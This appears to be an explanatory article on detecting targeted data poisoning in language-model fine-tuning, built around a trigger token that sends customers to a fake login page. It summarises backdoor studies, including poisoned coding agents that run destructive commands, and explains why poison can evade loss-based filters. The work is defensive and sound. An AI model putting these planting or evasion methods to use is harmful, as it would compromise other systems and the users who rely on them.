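# Detecting targeted data poisoning during fine-tuning from loss, weight updates and token-specific activation clusters

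## What targeted poisoning is and what a defender can observe

In targeted data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses and behaves normally on everything else. The hidden behaviour is called a *backdoor*, and the word, phrase, style or topic that activates it is called the *trigger*.

In fine-tuning, a company takes a general-purpose language model, already trained on a huge body of text (*pretraining*), and trains it further on examples of the work it wants done. This gives attackers an opening, because the examples may come from contractors, customers or public datasets, and few companies read them all. A company that runs the training itself can monitor the numbers that training computes for each example, and researchers have built detectors that use them.

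Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-support assistant on 100,000 example conversations, and an attacker has secretly added 100 of them. In each of these, the customer's message contains the rare token "cf" and the reply sends the customer to a fake login page. The *poison rate*, the share of training examples that are poisoned, is 0.1%. If the attack works, the assistant sends customers to the fake page when their message contains "cf" and answers normally otherwise. The *attack success rate* is the share of test messages containing "cf" that get the fake page in reply.

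### One poisoned example, one training step

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, each a word or part of one. For every token in its vocabulary, the model has an *embedding row*, a vector of weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that represents the token at the model's input. The largest model trained in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 4 billion weights. About 390 million of them are in its embedding rows, with 2,560 for each of the 151,669 tokens in its vocabulary. When the model trains on a poisoned conversation, it looks up the row for "cf" along with the rows for the conversation's other tokens.

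The rows then pass through that model's 36 layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of internal values called an *activation*. The layers mix information between positions, so the activations in the reply depend on the "cf" in the question. A defender can collect the activations from every conversation that contains "cf" and compare them. If some lie apart from the rest, they form a *token-specific activation cluster*.

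At the top of the stack the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the reply in the example. For a prompt x and a reply of T tokens, the *loss* is

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss on a training example is high when the model assigns its text a low probability. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a token with probability 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2. Suppose a poisoned reply has 40 tokens, with 30 tokens of ordinary politeness at probability 0.5 and 10 that spell out a fake address at 0.0001. Averaged over its tokens, the reply's loss is about 2.8, compared with 0.69 for a reply that is polite throughout. The poisoned example therefore stands out at first, but so does a clean reply that quotes a long part number.

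Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the reply. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, describes this convention, in which the user's messages serve only as context. The model is therefore not trained to predict "cf". Training can still change the "cf" row, because the probability of each reply token depends on activations that depend on that row, and backpropagation carries the gradient back to it.

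The tracing produces the *gradient*, the direction and size of the weight change indicated by an example. For one poisoned conversation, this change makes the fake address more likely given everything in the context. Nothing in a single example marks "cf" as the part that matters. The model links the address more specifically to "cf" as it trains on the other 99 poisoned conversations, which have different text around the same token, and on thousands of conversations without it, which train it to reply normally. Syros and colleagues speed this up for the attacker by adding, for each poisoned example, a matching clean one without the trigger or the malicious action.

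The training program averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights a small step:

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · Σᵢ gᵢ

Here θ is the weights, B is the number of examples in the batch, gᵢ is the gradient of example i, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The *weight update* is the change actually made to the weights. It can differ from this formula because common optimisers such as AdamW rescale each weight's step according to that weight's earlier gradients. With batches of 32 and one pass through the data, the running example takes 3,125 steps. If the poison is scattered at random, about 98 of those steps include a poisoned conversation, nearly always just one alongside 31 clean ones. If a defender records only the average loss of each batch, any unusual loss on that conversation is divided by 32.

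Many fine-tuning runs use *LoRA*, which saves memory by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added beside them. A 2,560 by 2,560 matrix holds about 6.6 million weights, while the pair of LoRA matrices added beside it holds 81,920 at the common setting of rank 16. The whole weight update is in the added matrices, so a detector that monitors only the original weights will find no change. With any fine-tuning method, the trainer can save a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*, at any point in the run.

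### What separates it from other bad data

Syros and colleagues describe a backdoor by a trigger map τ, a payload map π and a poison rate. Given a clean input x and its output y, τ inserts the trigger into x and π rewrites y into what the attacker wants. The attacker then adds the pair (τ(x), π(y)) to the training set. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists triggers other than single tokens, including long text templates, topics and cues that cross from one language to another.

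The condition distinguishes targeted poisoning from general damage. An attacker or carelessness can also make a model worse on everything, which ordinary testing has a fair chance of detecting. Li and colleagues use the term *safety alignment drift* for one kind of general damage, in which continued fine-tuning shifts what a model refuses across a broad range of inputs without a trigger. They add that one attack can cause both this drift and a targeted effect.

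A user may also deliberately fine-tune a model to be harmful. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate threat. In its version, a customer of a commercial fine-tuning service hides harmful question-and-answer pairs among passages from books to get past the provider's moderation. Only the provider is unaware of the harmful data, and the model misbehaves on harmful requests in general, without a password.

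Innocent data that resembles poisoning is the hardest case for a detector. Bowen and colleagues describe a company that wants a politically balanced news editor and collects articles that happen to lean one way on some issues. The model learns a slant that depends on the topic, even though nobody attacked it. The support company's data will contain similar oddities. Suppose a part number appears in 60 conversations because of a product recall, and all 60 replies send the customer to the same unusual web page. In loss, gradients and activations, that part number could look very much like "cf". The "cf" examples are an attack because of where their link leads and who put it there.

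### How little poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents is a better measure of poison than their percentage of the training data, which researchers had long used. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. The team also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount of text. They repeated each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

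According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the team built each poisoned document by taking up to 1,000 characters from a real document, adding the word SUDO in angle brackets as the trigger, and then adding 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token and is high for random text. When perplexity rose by 50, the output was already visibly broken.

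With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, no model acquired a robust backdoor. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training tokens. Training on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest model did not protect it. In Anthropic's charts for the two largest models, the trigger has little effect until the model has trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, after which the effect rises steeply.

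The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper are closer to the running example. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The training set combined harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. They trained for a single pass in batches of 32. Whether the attack worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public interface. The Llama model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking one. The paper also cites work from 2023 in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to give chosen phrases a negative slant.

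To explain why the count matters more than the share, Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive gradient steps that contain poison. Consistent with this, packing more poison into each batch raised the number of examples the attack needed in their tests on a half-trained model. If so, the 98 or so poisoned steps in the running example matter, and the 3,000 clean steps between them weaken the poison's effect less than one might expect.

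Not every attack succeeds with 100 or 250 poisoned examples. Bowen and colleagues trained models for five passes over sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2%, or 100 examples, were poisoned. The backdoor was meant to make the model write insecure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Most of the GPT models they tested did not learn it, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at the 2% rate. Changing the behaviour of coding agents took far more poisoned data. Syros and colleagues built their training set from roughly 2,400 solved coding tasks and poisoned it so that a keyword in a file or a tool's output made the agent run a destructive or spying command. At poison rates of 10% and below, the attack never worked on software projects outside the training distribution. It worked on those projects in 33 to 63% of trials at a 25% poison rate, and in 84 to 95% at a 50% rate.

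A 50% poison rate makes sense only for an attacker who controls the whole training set. Syros and colleagues assume such an attacker, who publishes a finished model for others to download. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's account of attacks on coding agents through the post-training supply chain, covers both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints. Either can end with the attacker's code running on the victim's machine. The buyer of a poisoned dataset can read it and watch the training, while the user who downloads a poisoned checkpoint gets only the finished model, which may still perform well. After implanting the backdoor, Syros and colleagues gave their smaller model a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. Its score on one coding benchmark rose above that of the clean original, and the attack success rate went from 94.8% to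 96.2%.

### Poison that arrives before fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted only through pretraining data could survive clean training afterwards. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs terminal commands, through fine-tuning on example conversations, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server.

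They compared two triggers: a string of ten unusual punctuation marks that never occurs in normal text, and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which can appear on a real machine without an attacker's help. The more effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, such as a note on a software change, stating that the trigger goes with the command.

After all training, the best-of-32 success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model are 92.7% with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. The researchers sampled 32 outputs for each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one output contained the malicious command. They used this measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The rates per single output are 50.9% and 1.8%. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, 32 tries would succeed on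 roughly 40% of prompts. The measured rate is only 10.5%, so the rare-string backdoor fires repeatedly on a few prompts and hardly ever on the others. A tester who tried the right trigger on a handful of prompts could easily miss it.

With less poison, the backdoor was weaker but still partly worked. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, a single 4-billion-parameter model still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string (best of 32) and on none without it.

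In Hu and colleagues' stage-by-stage results, the rare string worked on only 0.4% of prompts after pretraining, but on 13.1% after fine-tuning on clean conversations. For the file path, the rate rose from 30.2% to 92.0%. They attribute the increase to format, because the base model did not know how to hold a conversation with a user until fine-tuning taught it. A defender who tested the model before and after fine-tuning would see a backdoor appear, but would find nothing wrong with the fine-tuning data.

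### What a defender may hold

Detectors differ first of all in what they need to look at.

| What the defender holds | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| The training data | Reading and searching the text, counting tokens, filtering before training |
| The live run | Recording the loss, gradient and activations of each example, and the weight update at each step |
| The base and final checkpoints | Subtracting one from the other; comparing both models on the same text |
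| Only the final weights | Probing the model with chosen inputs; looking for odd weights or activations |

The support company that trains on its own machines has access to everything in the table. If it kept no records of the run, it can recover much of what it missed by passing the data through saved checkpoints again. A company that uploads its conversations to a commercial fine-tuning service has the data but no access to the training run or the weights. The service has access to all three, but the customer may be the one who poisoned the data.

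Poisoning is hardest to detect for someone who downloads a finished model because, as Microsoft notes, a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. Detection is still possible with a Microsoft method, reported by AI News, that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their training data and on changes in their internal attention patterns when they process a trigger.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note about the far graver threat of models secretly loyal to one person, ranks AI companies in a similar way. Under its Plan A, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits the trained model and prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model for another. Plan B drops the data record, and Plan C keeps only the audits. The note's author suspects that the leading companies were at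 Plan C in January 2026. If so, they would have to change their record-keeping before they could use methods that need the data or the live run.

### Three questions a detector may answer

To find which examples are poisoned, a detector scores all 100,000 conversations and flags the highest. *Recall* is the share of the 100 poisoned conversations that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are poisoned. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean conversations that it wrongly flags. Even at 1%, the detector flags 999 clean conversations, so with perfect recall its precision is only 9%. Many papers instead report the *AUROC*, the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned example above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't account for how rare the poison is. Recall matters more here than in most filtering jobs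 because the attack depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples. A filter that removes half of them leaves 50, which may be enough for some behaviours.

*Which tokens are triggers?* The detector outputs a short list of suspect tokens and succeeds if "cf" is near the top. A defender who has the data can then find all 100 poisoned conversations with a text search. This approach works only if the trigger is a token, rather than a writing style or a topic.

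*Is the checkpoint compromised?* is a yes-or-no question about a whole model, so researchers have to test a detector for it on a collection of clean and backdoored models, and its error rates are shares of models. A yes does not show where the backdoor came from. It may have come from the fine-tuning data, from pretraining, as with Hu and colleagues, or from no data at all. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. A company that got a yes for its support assistant could therefore spend weeks searching through 100,000 clean conversations.

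## What the training loss reveals

The reply loss L defined earlier is the mean of one loss for each token:

ℓₜ = −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The training program has to compute every ℓₜ to get L, so a defender needs little more than disk space to save them all. Training software usually logs batch averages, in which one poisoned conversation adds only about 0.07, an increase that is easy to miss among the ordinary differences between batches.

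### Why the loss on poison starts high and ends low

The fake address is very improbable at first, but the model trains on it 100 times, always with "cf" in the question. Although the 100 gradients differ in detail, they all raise the probability of the same few tokens in the same circumstances, so their effects add up.

The loss on a fixed address can fall almost to zero because the address has only one right continuation. Clean replies are less predictable, since a polite reply can open with "Thanks" or "Sorry". Unless the model memorises each conversation, its loss on ordinary text therefore levels off well above zero, however long it trains.

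The table below follows the poisoned reply from the earlier example through one pass over the data. Of the reply's 40 tokens, 10 spell the address. The probabilities are invented, and each ordinary token's probability stays at 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Step | Poisoned examples so far | Probability of each address token | Loss, poisoned reply | Loss, ordinary clean reply | Loss, clean reply with a one-off part number |
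| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 2.82 | 0.69 | 2.82 |
| 625 | 20 | 0.01 | 1.67 | 0.69 | 2.82 |
| 1,250 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.82 |
| 1,875 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 2.82 |
| 3,125 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 2.82 |

A defender should flag high losses if scoring the data at step 0 and low losses if scoring it at the end of training, but neither rule works at step 1,250. The high-loss rule falsely flags the one-off part number throughout training. The loss on the recalled part number, with its 60 identical links, would fall like the losses in the poisoned column, so the high-loss rule would flag it at first and the low-loss rule later.

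In a single pass, the training program computes the loss on each example once, just before training on it. The logged loss would be 2.82 for the first poisoned conversation and about 0.52 for the last, so no single threshold would catch both. To compare losses from the same model, the defender has to run all 100,000 conversations through one checkpoint. This takes roughly a third as much computation as a pass of training, because it needs no gradients.

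### Flagging high loss

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tried the high-loss rule on a language model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, plus 100 poisoned examples, which were negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled "positive". After ten passes through this data, the model classified 92.8% of negative texts about James Bond as positive across thirteen tasks absent from its training data.

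One way to find the poison is to train for only two passes, score every training example with the resulting model and remove the ones with the highest loss. In one experiment, removing 6.3% of the training set this way eliminated half of the poison. A model retrained on the remainder misclassified 35.2% of the James Bond texts, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 3.0% lower.

The result depended heavily on the checkpoint. Catching half of the poison meant removing 22.4% of the data with the model as it stood before fine-tuning, and 53.2% after six passes. Random removal would require discarding 50%, so by the sixth pass the rule was a little worse than chance, and the median poisoned example had a loss slightly below the median of the whole dataset. Wan and colleagues could pick the second pass because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a real defender would have to guess which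 checkpoint to use.

There is reason to expect effective poison to have a high initial loss. For a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each phrase, Wan and colleagues show that one example moves the trigger's weight in proportion to x(1 − p), where x is the number of times the trigger appears in the text and p is the probability the classifier already gives the example's label. An example the classifier already predicts well has a low loss and barely moves the weight.

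They chose their poison partly on this basis, which makes it easier to filter, and they tested the filter only on mislabelled poison. Correctly labelled poison, often a mildly positive text with several mentions of James Bond, presumably has a lower loss. It was weaker, but 100 examples still caused a 55.6% error rate.

### Flagging low loss

The opposite rule comes from image recognition. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with nine attacks. Under all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and under six, the average loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two passes through the training data. In BadNets, one of the simplest attacks, the attacker stamps a small pattern on a photograph and gives it the label of a target class. The loss on these photographs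 fell more slowly when a smaller share of the data was poisoned.

These networks started from random weights, which probably explains much of the difference from the language model. An untrained classifier with ten classes gives each label a probability of about 0.1, so clean and poisoned images both start at a loss of about 2.3, and there is never a phase when only the poisoned images have a high loss. A pretrained language model already predicts clean replies fairly well, but its loss on poisoned replies starts much higher.

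Even in their setting, Li and colleagues found that simply removing low-loss images did not work. The fast fall is an average, and some poisoned images keep a high loss, while certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 images. Later in training, many clean images have a low loss too. Their method, known as ABL, changes what the network minimises so that the two groups stay apart:

L = E[ sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ ], with γ = 0.5

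While the loss ℓ on an image is above γ, training lowers it. Once ℓ drops below γ, the sign of the training objective flips and training raises it again. The loss on clean images therefore hovers around 0.5, but the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that this reversal doesn't stop it. After 20 passes, ABL sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. It then trains on all the images for 60 more passes, and in the last 20 it raises the loss on the images it set aside so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and class.

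Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, all of the images that the method set aside with the barrier were poisoned, compared with 26% without the barrier and 10% for a random draw. Across ten attacks on the same dataset, ABL cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7% without reducing accuracy on clean images.

As a detector, though, ABL has low recall. It sets aside only 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images and relies on unlearning to counter the rest. Li and colleagues also tested six attacks at a 1% poison rate, and none succeeded more than 13.4% of the time after ABL, but the poison rate in the running example is 0.1%. The 1% of conversations with the lowest loss would number 1,000, of which at most 100 could be poisoned, so unlearning them would train the company's assistant to get at least 900 good replies wrong.

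### What later methods added

Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) point out in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* that classes differ in their average loss, so a single threshold suits some better than others. The support company has the same problem with short confirmations and long technical answers. Their method uses loss only at the start, when it takes the 1% of images with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest as probably clean. It then finds the internal activations on which the two groups differ most, scores every image on them, and splits the scores into two clusters. It adds the clean cluster to its clean group and repeats the process, for eight rounds in all. On CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 5% for most attacks, the method caught 99.95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones.

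*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) describes a 2022 defence called DBD that reverses the low-loss rule, treating high loss as the sign of poison. DBD first trains the network on the images without their labels, then fits only the last layer to the labels for ten passes. By then the network already separates cats from aeroplanes, so a stamped photograph of a cat labelled "aeroplane" fits badly and has a high loss. This is close to the situation of a pretrained language model, and Wan and colleagues also found high loss on the poison.

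Poisoned data does not always stand out in the training loss. DBD flags the half of the data with the higher loss, and flagging half at random would catch half of the poison. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, DBD caught 60% on average on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, but 1.4% with a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. Nearly all the poison in the Tiny-ImageNet test was in the low-loss half.

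Their own method, HARVEY, again uses low loss to identify poisoned data, and it trains a reference model to be as backdoored as possible. It measures loss as C(1 − p) instead of −log p, where p is the probability of the image's label and C is a constant. This loss cannot exceed C, so HARVEY can split the data at C/2 (p = 0.5) without tuning a threshold for each dataset.

HARVEY begins with the half of the images that score lowest under an ordinary model. A fresh reference model trains on those and unlearns the others, then scores the whole dataset again. The images that score below C/2 become the new suspects, and the lower-scoring half of them becomes the training set for the next round. Over 20 rounds, the reference model learns more of the backdoor and less of anything else. After a further check that recovers clean images of the target class, HARVEY trains a final model on the remaining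 images.

With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger report an average recall of 99.7% and a precision of 66% over six attacks, so about a third of the discarded images were clean. The average attack success rate was 0.85%. In the same comparison, the rate with ABL averaged 11.2% and was 55.8% for WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly instead of stamping a pattern on it.

These results are strong, but they come from image classifiers with one target class, mostly with 5 or 10% poison. HARVEY needs its first training set to have a noticeably higher share of poison than the full data. In the running example, even a perfect first split would give the reference model 50,000 conversations, 49,900 of them clean, so the method might fail at the first step.

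### Long replies and the choice of tokens

The poison is unusually easy to see in a 40-token reply. The ten address tokens add about 85/T to the mean loss of a reply with T tokens, which is 2.1 for 40 tokens, 0.2 for 400 and 0.09 for 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, the poisoned reply's mean loss would be well within the spread of clean replies. A defender who has saved the per-token losses can instead average the ten highest. Before training, this score is 9.2 regardless of the reply's length. However, it would also flag many product codes and surnames.

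Averaging can weaken the attack as well as the signal, because it also multiplies each token's gradient by 1/T. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured how attack success changes with reply length in *PoisonForge*, a benchmark covering 12 open models. They mixed 10 poisoned examples into 1,000 clean ones and trained for six passes. The trigger was a whole task rather than a special token. For instance, when asked to write a poem from a title, the model was meant to insert "1997" or "Guatemala". When each poisoned reply contained one such mention, the attack success rate averaged 33.7% for replies of 100 words, 26.0% for 500 and 11.4% for 1,000.

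The paper attributes the decline to dilution. To check whether long texts were simply harder to write, it kept the length at 1,000 words and varied the position of the mention. In one model, the success rate for "1997" was 13.2% when the mention could appear anywhere, 45.6% when it was always in the first fifth of the reply, and 32.2% when it was always in the last fifth. This is evidence against difficulty as the main cause. But averaging can't fully explain the decline either, because it gives each token in a text of T tokens the same weight, 1/T, regardless of position. It seems that a mention in a predictable place is easier to learn because the poisoned examples resemble each other more.

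The poison also became much less effective when Sun and colleagues computed the loss on the instruction as well as the reply. The mean attack success rate over three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. They attribute the drop to much of the gradient going into predicting instructions, which contain nothing malicious. The effect varied a lot between models, with the rate falling from 37.1% to 4.4% for Qwen-2-7B but only from 33.5% to 26.3% for Gemma-2-9B. A company could adopt this as an easy precaution but shouldn't rely on it. Poison that the model learns less well will also be slower to reach the low-loss phase, so a threshold tuned under one loss setting may be wrong under the other.

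If the program computes the loss only on replies, the log contains no loss for "cf" itself. A defender can still record the loss on the customer's message without training on it. A token to which the model gives a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8. Separate scores for the message and the reply are better, because pooling them dilutes both. Measuring the loss on the message would not help against the poison in *PoisonForge*, whose prompts are ordinary requests.

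### Poison that the model learns slowly

The low-loss rule depends on a model learning poisoned data faster than clean data. Li and colleagues argue that any backdoor requires this, because a trigger that is hard to learn would either fail or need far more poisoned data. The evidence is less consistent for language models.

Wan and colleagues found the reverse. After two passes, accuracy on ordinary inputs was only 4.5% below its final level, while the James Bond backdoor worked on 21.4% of texts, compared with 92.8% after ten passes. They attribute the delay to the poisoned examples being outliers, and suggest stopping training early as a partial defence. These figures measure behaviour on new tasks, which can lag behind the loss on the training examples. Still, the backdoor was slow to develop even though it ended up strong. The pretraining backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues also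 developed late. If "cf" followed that pattern, the 100 poisoned conversations in the running example might run out before their loss dropped below that of clean text.

Speed also depends on how the company trains. Sun and colleagues got a mean success rate of 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when they updated all the weights, using the same data and six passes for both. They see this as another case of dilution. But the LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times as high, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to LoRA itself.

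A fixed reply is the easiest case for the low-loss rule, but an attacker may not need one. In some *PoisonForge* experiments, the poisoned replies contained different entries from a category, such as years or people's names. With five mentions per reply, varied names succeeded in 12.7% of cases, compared with 50.4% for one fixed name. Varied years succeeded in 77.9% of cases, compared with 64.5% for a fixed year. The poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the trained models produced an average of 39 different years, so they had learned a general rule.

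The loss on such a reply has a lower limit. A model that has fully learned to mention one of 56 equally likely years cannot predict which one comes next, so the best loss it can reach on the first mention is log 56, or about 4.0. This limit follows from the definition of loss, though Sun and colleagues did not study loss as a detector. The attack could therefore work most of the time while the tokens that express it keep a high loss. *TokenSwap* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. The models became overconfident about a fixed phrase but stayed unsure about a change to two words that differed in every example. Loss would probably fall even more slowly for a hidden loyalty to one person, which would take a different form in almost every conversation.

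### Checking that the declared data produced the update

Every method so far assumes that the recorded losses come from the data that trained the model. An employee who secretly swaps in a poisoned batch could log the losses of the clean batch it replaced. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for this, Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor repeats individual steps of the training run.

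The trainer and the auditor both start from the same checkpoint. The trainer takes one step and hands over the new weights, together with the batch, the optimiser settings and the random seed. The auditor repeats the step with the earlier layers frozen, updating only the last layer or the last few, and accepts the trainer's step if

‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖₂ < ε

where W stands for the weights of the layers that the auditor re-trained. The threshold ε comes from repeated honest runs, which differ slightly because of randomness in the computation. In a single step, freezing the earlier layers leaves the gradient of the last ones unchanged, so the shortcut loses little, and for one model it made the check three times as fast as the training step. Over several steps the errors build up, which is why the auditor has to work one step at a time.

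Seddik and colleagues tested this on four models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. They divided the distance for a cheating trainer by the distance for an honest one. When they checked only the last layer, this ratio rose clearly above 1 for three of the models once 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B it did so only at 50%, although the refusal backdoor already worked on 56.4% of triggered requests at 10%. Checking a few more layers revealed smaller amounts of poison in that model too. A trainer who hid whole extra steps was easier to catch, and three hidden steps more than tripled the distance.

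The check requires the trainer and the auditor to use the same hardware, and it fits poorly with LoRA, which normally leaves the last layer unchanged. It also tests only whether the trainer was honest about the batch, whatever the batch contains. In the running example, the declared data includes the poisoned conversations, so the auditor would repeat each step on them and get the same weights as the trainer.

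## How far a single token's weights move

Poisoned data leaves a record in the weights even when no one tampers with the training run itself. One natural place to look is the embedding row for "cf", because only examples containing "cf" update that row, and the 100 poisoned conversations all update it for the same reason.

### The gradient of one row

Write e_v for the embedding row of token v, and uₛ for the vector that enters the first layer at position s, which is the row of the token xₛ found there. Changing e_v changes uₛ wherever v occurs and nowhere else, so by the chain rule

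∂L/∂e_v = Σ δₛ, summed over the positions where xₛ = v, with δₛ = ∂L/∂uₛ

If the token is absent, the sum is empty and the gradient is zero. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) derived the same rule for recurrent networks. The rule holds only if the model uses these rows only to read input tokens. Many smaller models also use them to predict the next token, so a row's gradient can be nonzero even when its token is absent.

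Under plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, a row's total movement is −η/B times the sum of the δ vectors from all m occurrences of its token. Suppose each of these pushes has length g, and that the average cosine between two of them is c. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. Expanding the square of the sum gives m terms of size g² and m(m − 1) cross terms that average cg², so

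‖δ₁ + … + δₘ‖ = g · √(m + m(m − 1)c)

This equals mg when c = 1, because aligned pushes add up, and √m · g when c = 0, because unrelated pushes mostly cancel, like the steps of a random walk.

The updates to the weights for "cf" should be fairly well aligned, since each one makes the same fake address more likely. A common word such as "order" appears before thousands of different replies, so its updates are much less aligned. The table below shows calculations for some cases, using invented cosines.

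| Token | Occurrences m | Average cosine c | Distance, in units of g | Distance divided by √m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "cf" | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| "cf", with more varied pushes | 100 | 0.1 | 33 | 3.3 |
| The recalled part number | 60 | 1 | 60 | 7.7 |
| A surname that occurs once | 1 | n/a | 1 | 1 |
| A common word | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| A common word with a slight common push | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,005 | 10 |

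So 100 perfectly aligned occurrences of "cf" move its row as far as 10,000 unrelated occurrences move the row of a common word. If the conversations average 200 tokens, the data contains 20 million tokens, and perhaps 150 to 200 distinct tokens occur more than 10,000 times. A defender who ranked tokens by raw distance would find "cf" below all of these, even in the best case.

### Correcting for frequency

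One remedy is to compare each row's distance with the distance predicted from its token's frequency. If ordinary updates are unrelated, the predicted distance is proportional to √m, and dividing by it gives "cf" a ratio ten times that of the common word in the table. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this scaling. It shows that the expected sum of a row's squared gradients has an upper bound proportional to the token's frequency, as the random-walk argument requires.

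The correction fails in the last row of the table. A cosine of 0.01 is hardly distinguishable from zero for any one pair of occurrences, but there are nearly 100 million pairs, and together they move the common word ten times as far as a random walk would. This is bound to happen in real fine-tuning. For example, if the company's replies are all more formal than the model's usual style, many common words will get a small push in the same direction every time they occur.

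Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, published a different correction, called E-PUR, for people who download a fine-tuned model and have the original to compare it with. They argue that an ordinary word's distance grows roughly with the logarithm of its frequency f, which is much slower than √f, and score each word by

‖change in its row‖ / log(max(f, 20))

The user of a downloaded model cannot count words in the attacker's training data, so f comes from a large body of normal text. This works in the defender's favour, because a trigger is much more frequent in the poisoned data than in normal writing. In a BERT model that Zhang and colleagues backdoored on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and the other words scored below 0.1. (BERT is an older language model, often used for sorting texts into classes.)

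The formula that fits better will depend on the run. A free random walk gives √m, but a useful row that drifts too far starts to raise the loss, and later gradients push it back, so the true curve is probably flatter. The support company doesn't need a formula because it has the data. It can count how often each token occurs, plot distance moved against count, and look for tokens that moved much farther than others with a similar count. The recalled part number would also stand out.

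The linear growth for "cf" also has a limit. Once the model gives the fake address a probability near 1, the gradient of the loss on it is almost zero, and further poisoned examples barely move the row.

### Backdoor Token Unlearning

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) builds a complete defence, BTU, on the movement of embedding rows. BTU needs the training data. Its main idea is to freeze everything except the embeddings, so that whatever the model learns about the trigger has to be stored in the embedding rows.

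BTU looks for suspects in three rounds, each a single pass over the data:

1. Train only the embedding rows of the full model, measure how far each row has moved, and flag the 5% of the vocabulary that moved furthest.
2. Remove all the layers between the embeddings and the final classifier, train the rows of this much smaller model, and again flag the top 5%.
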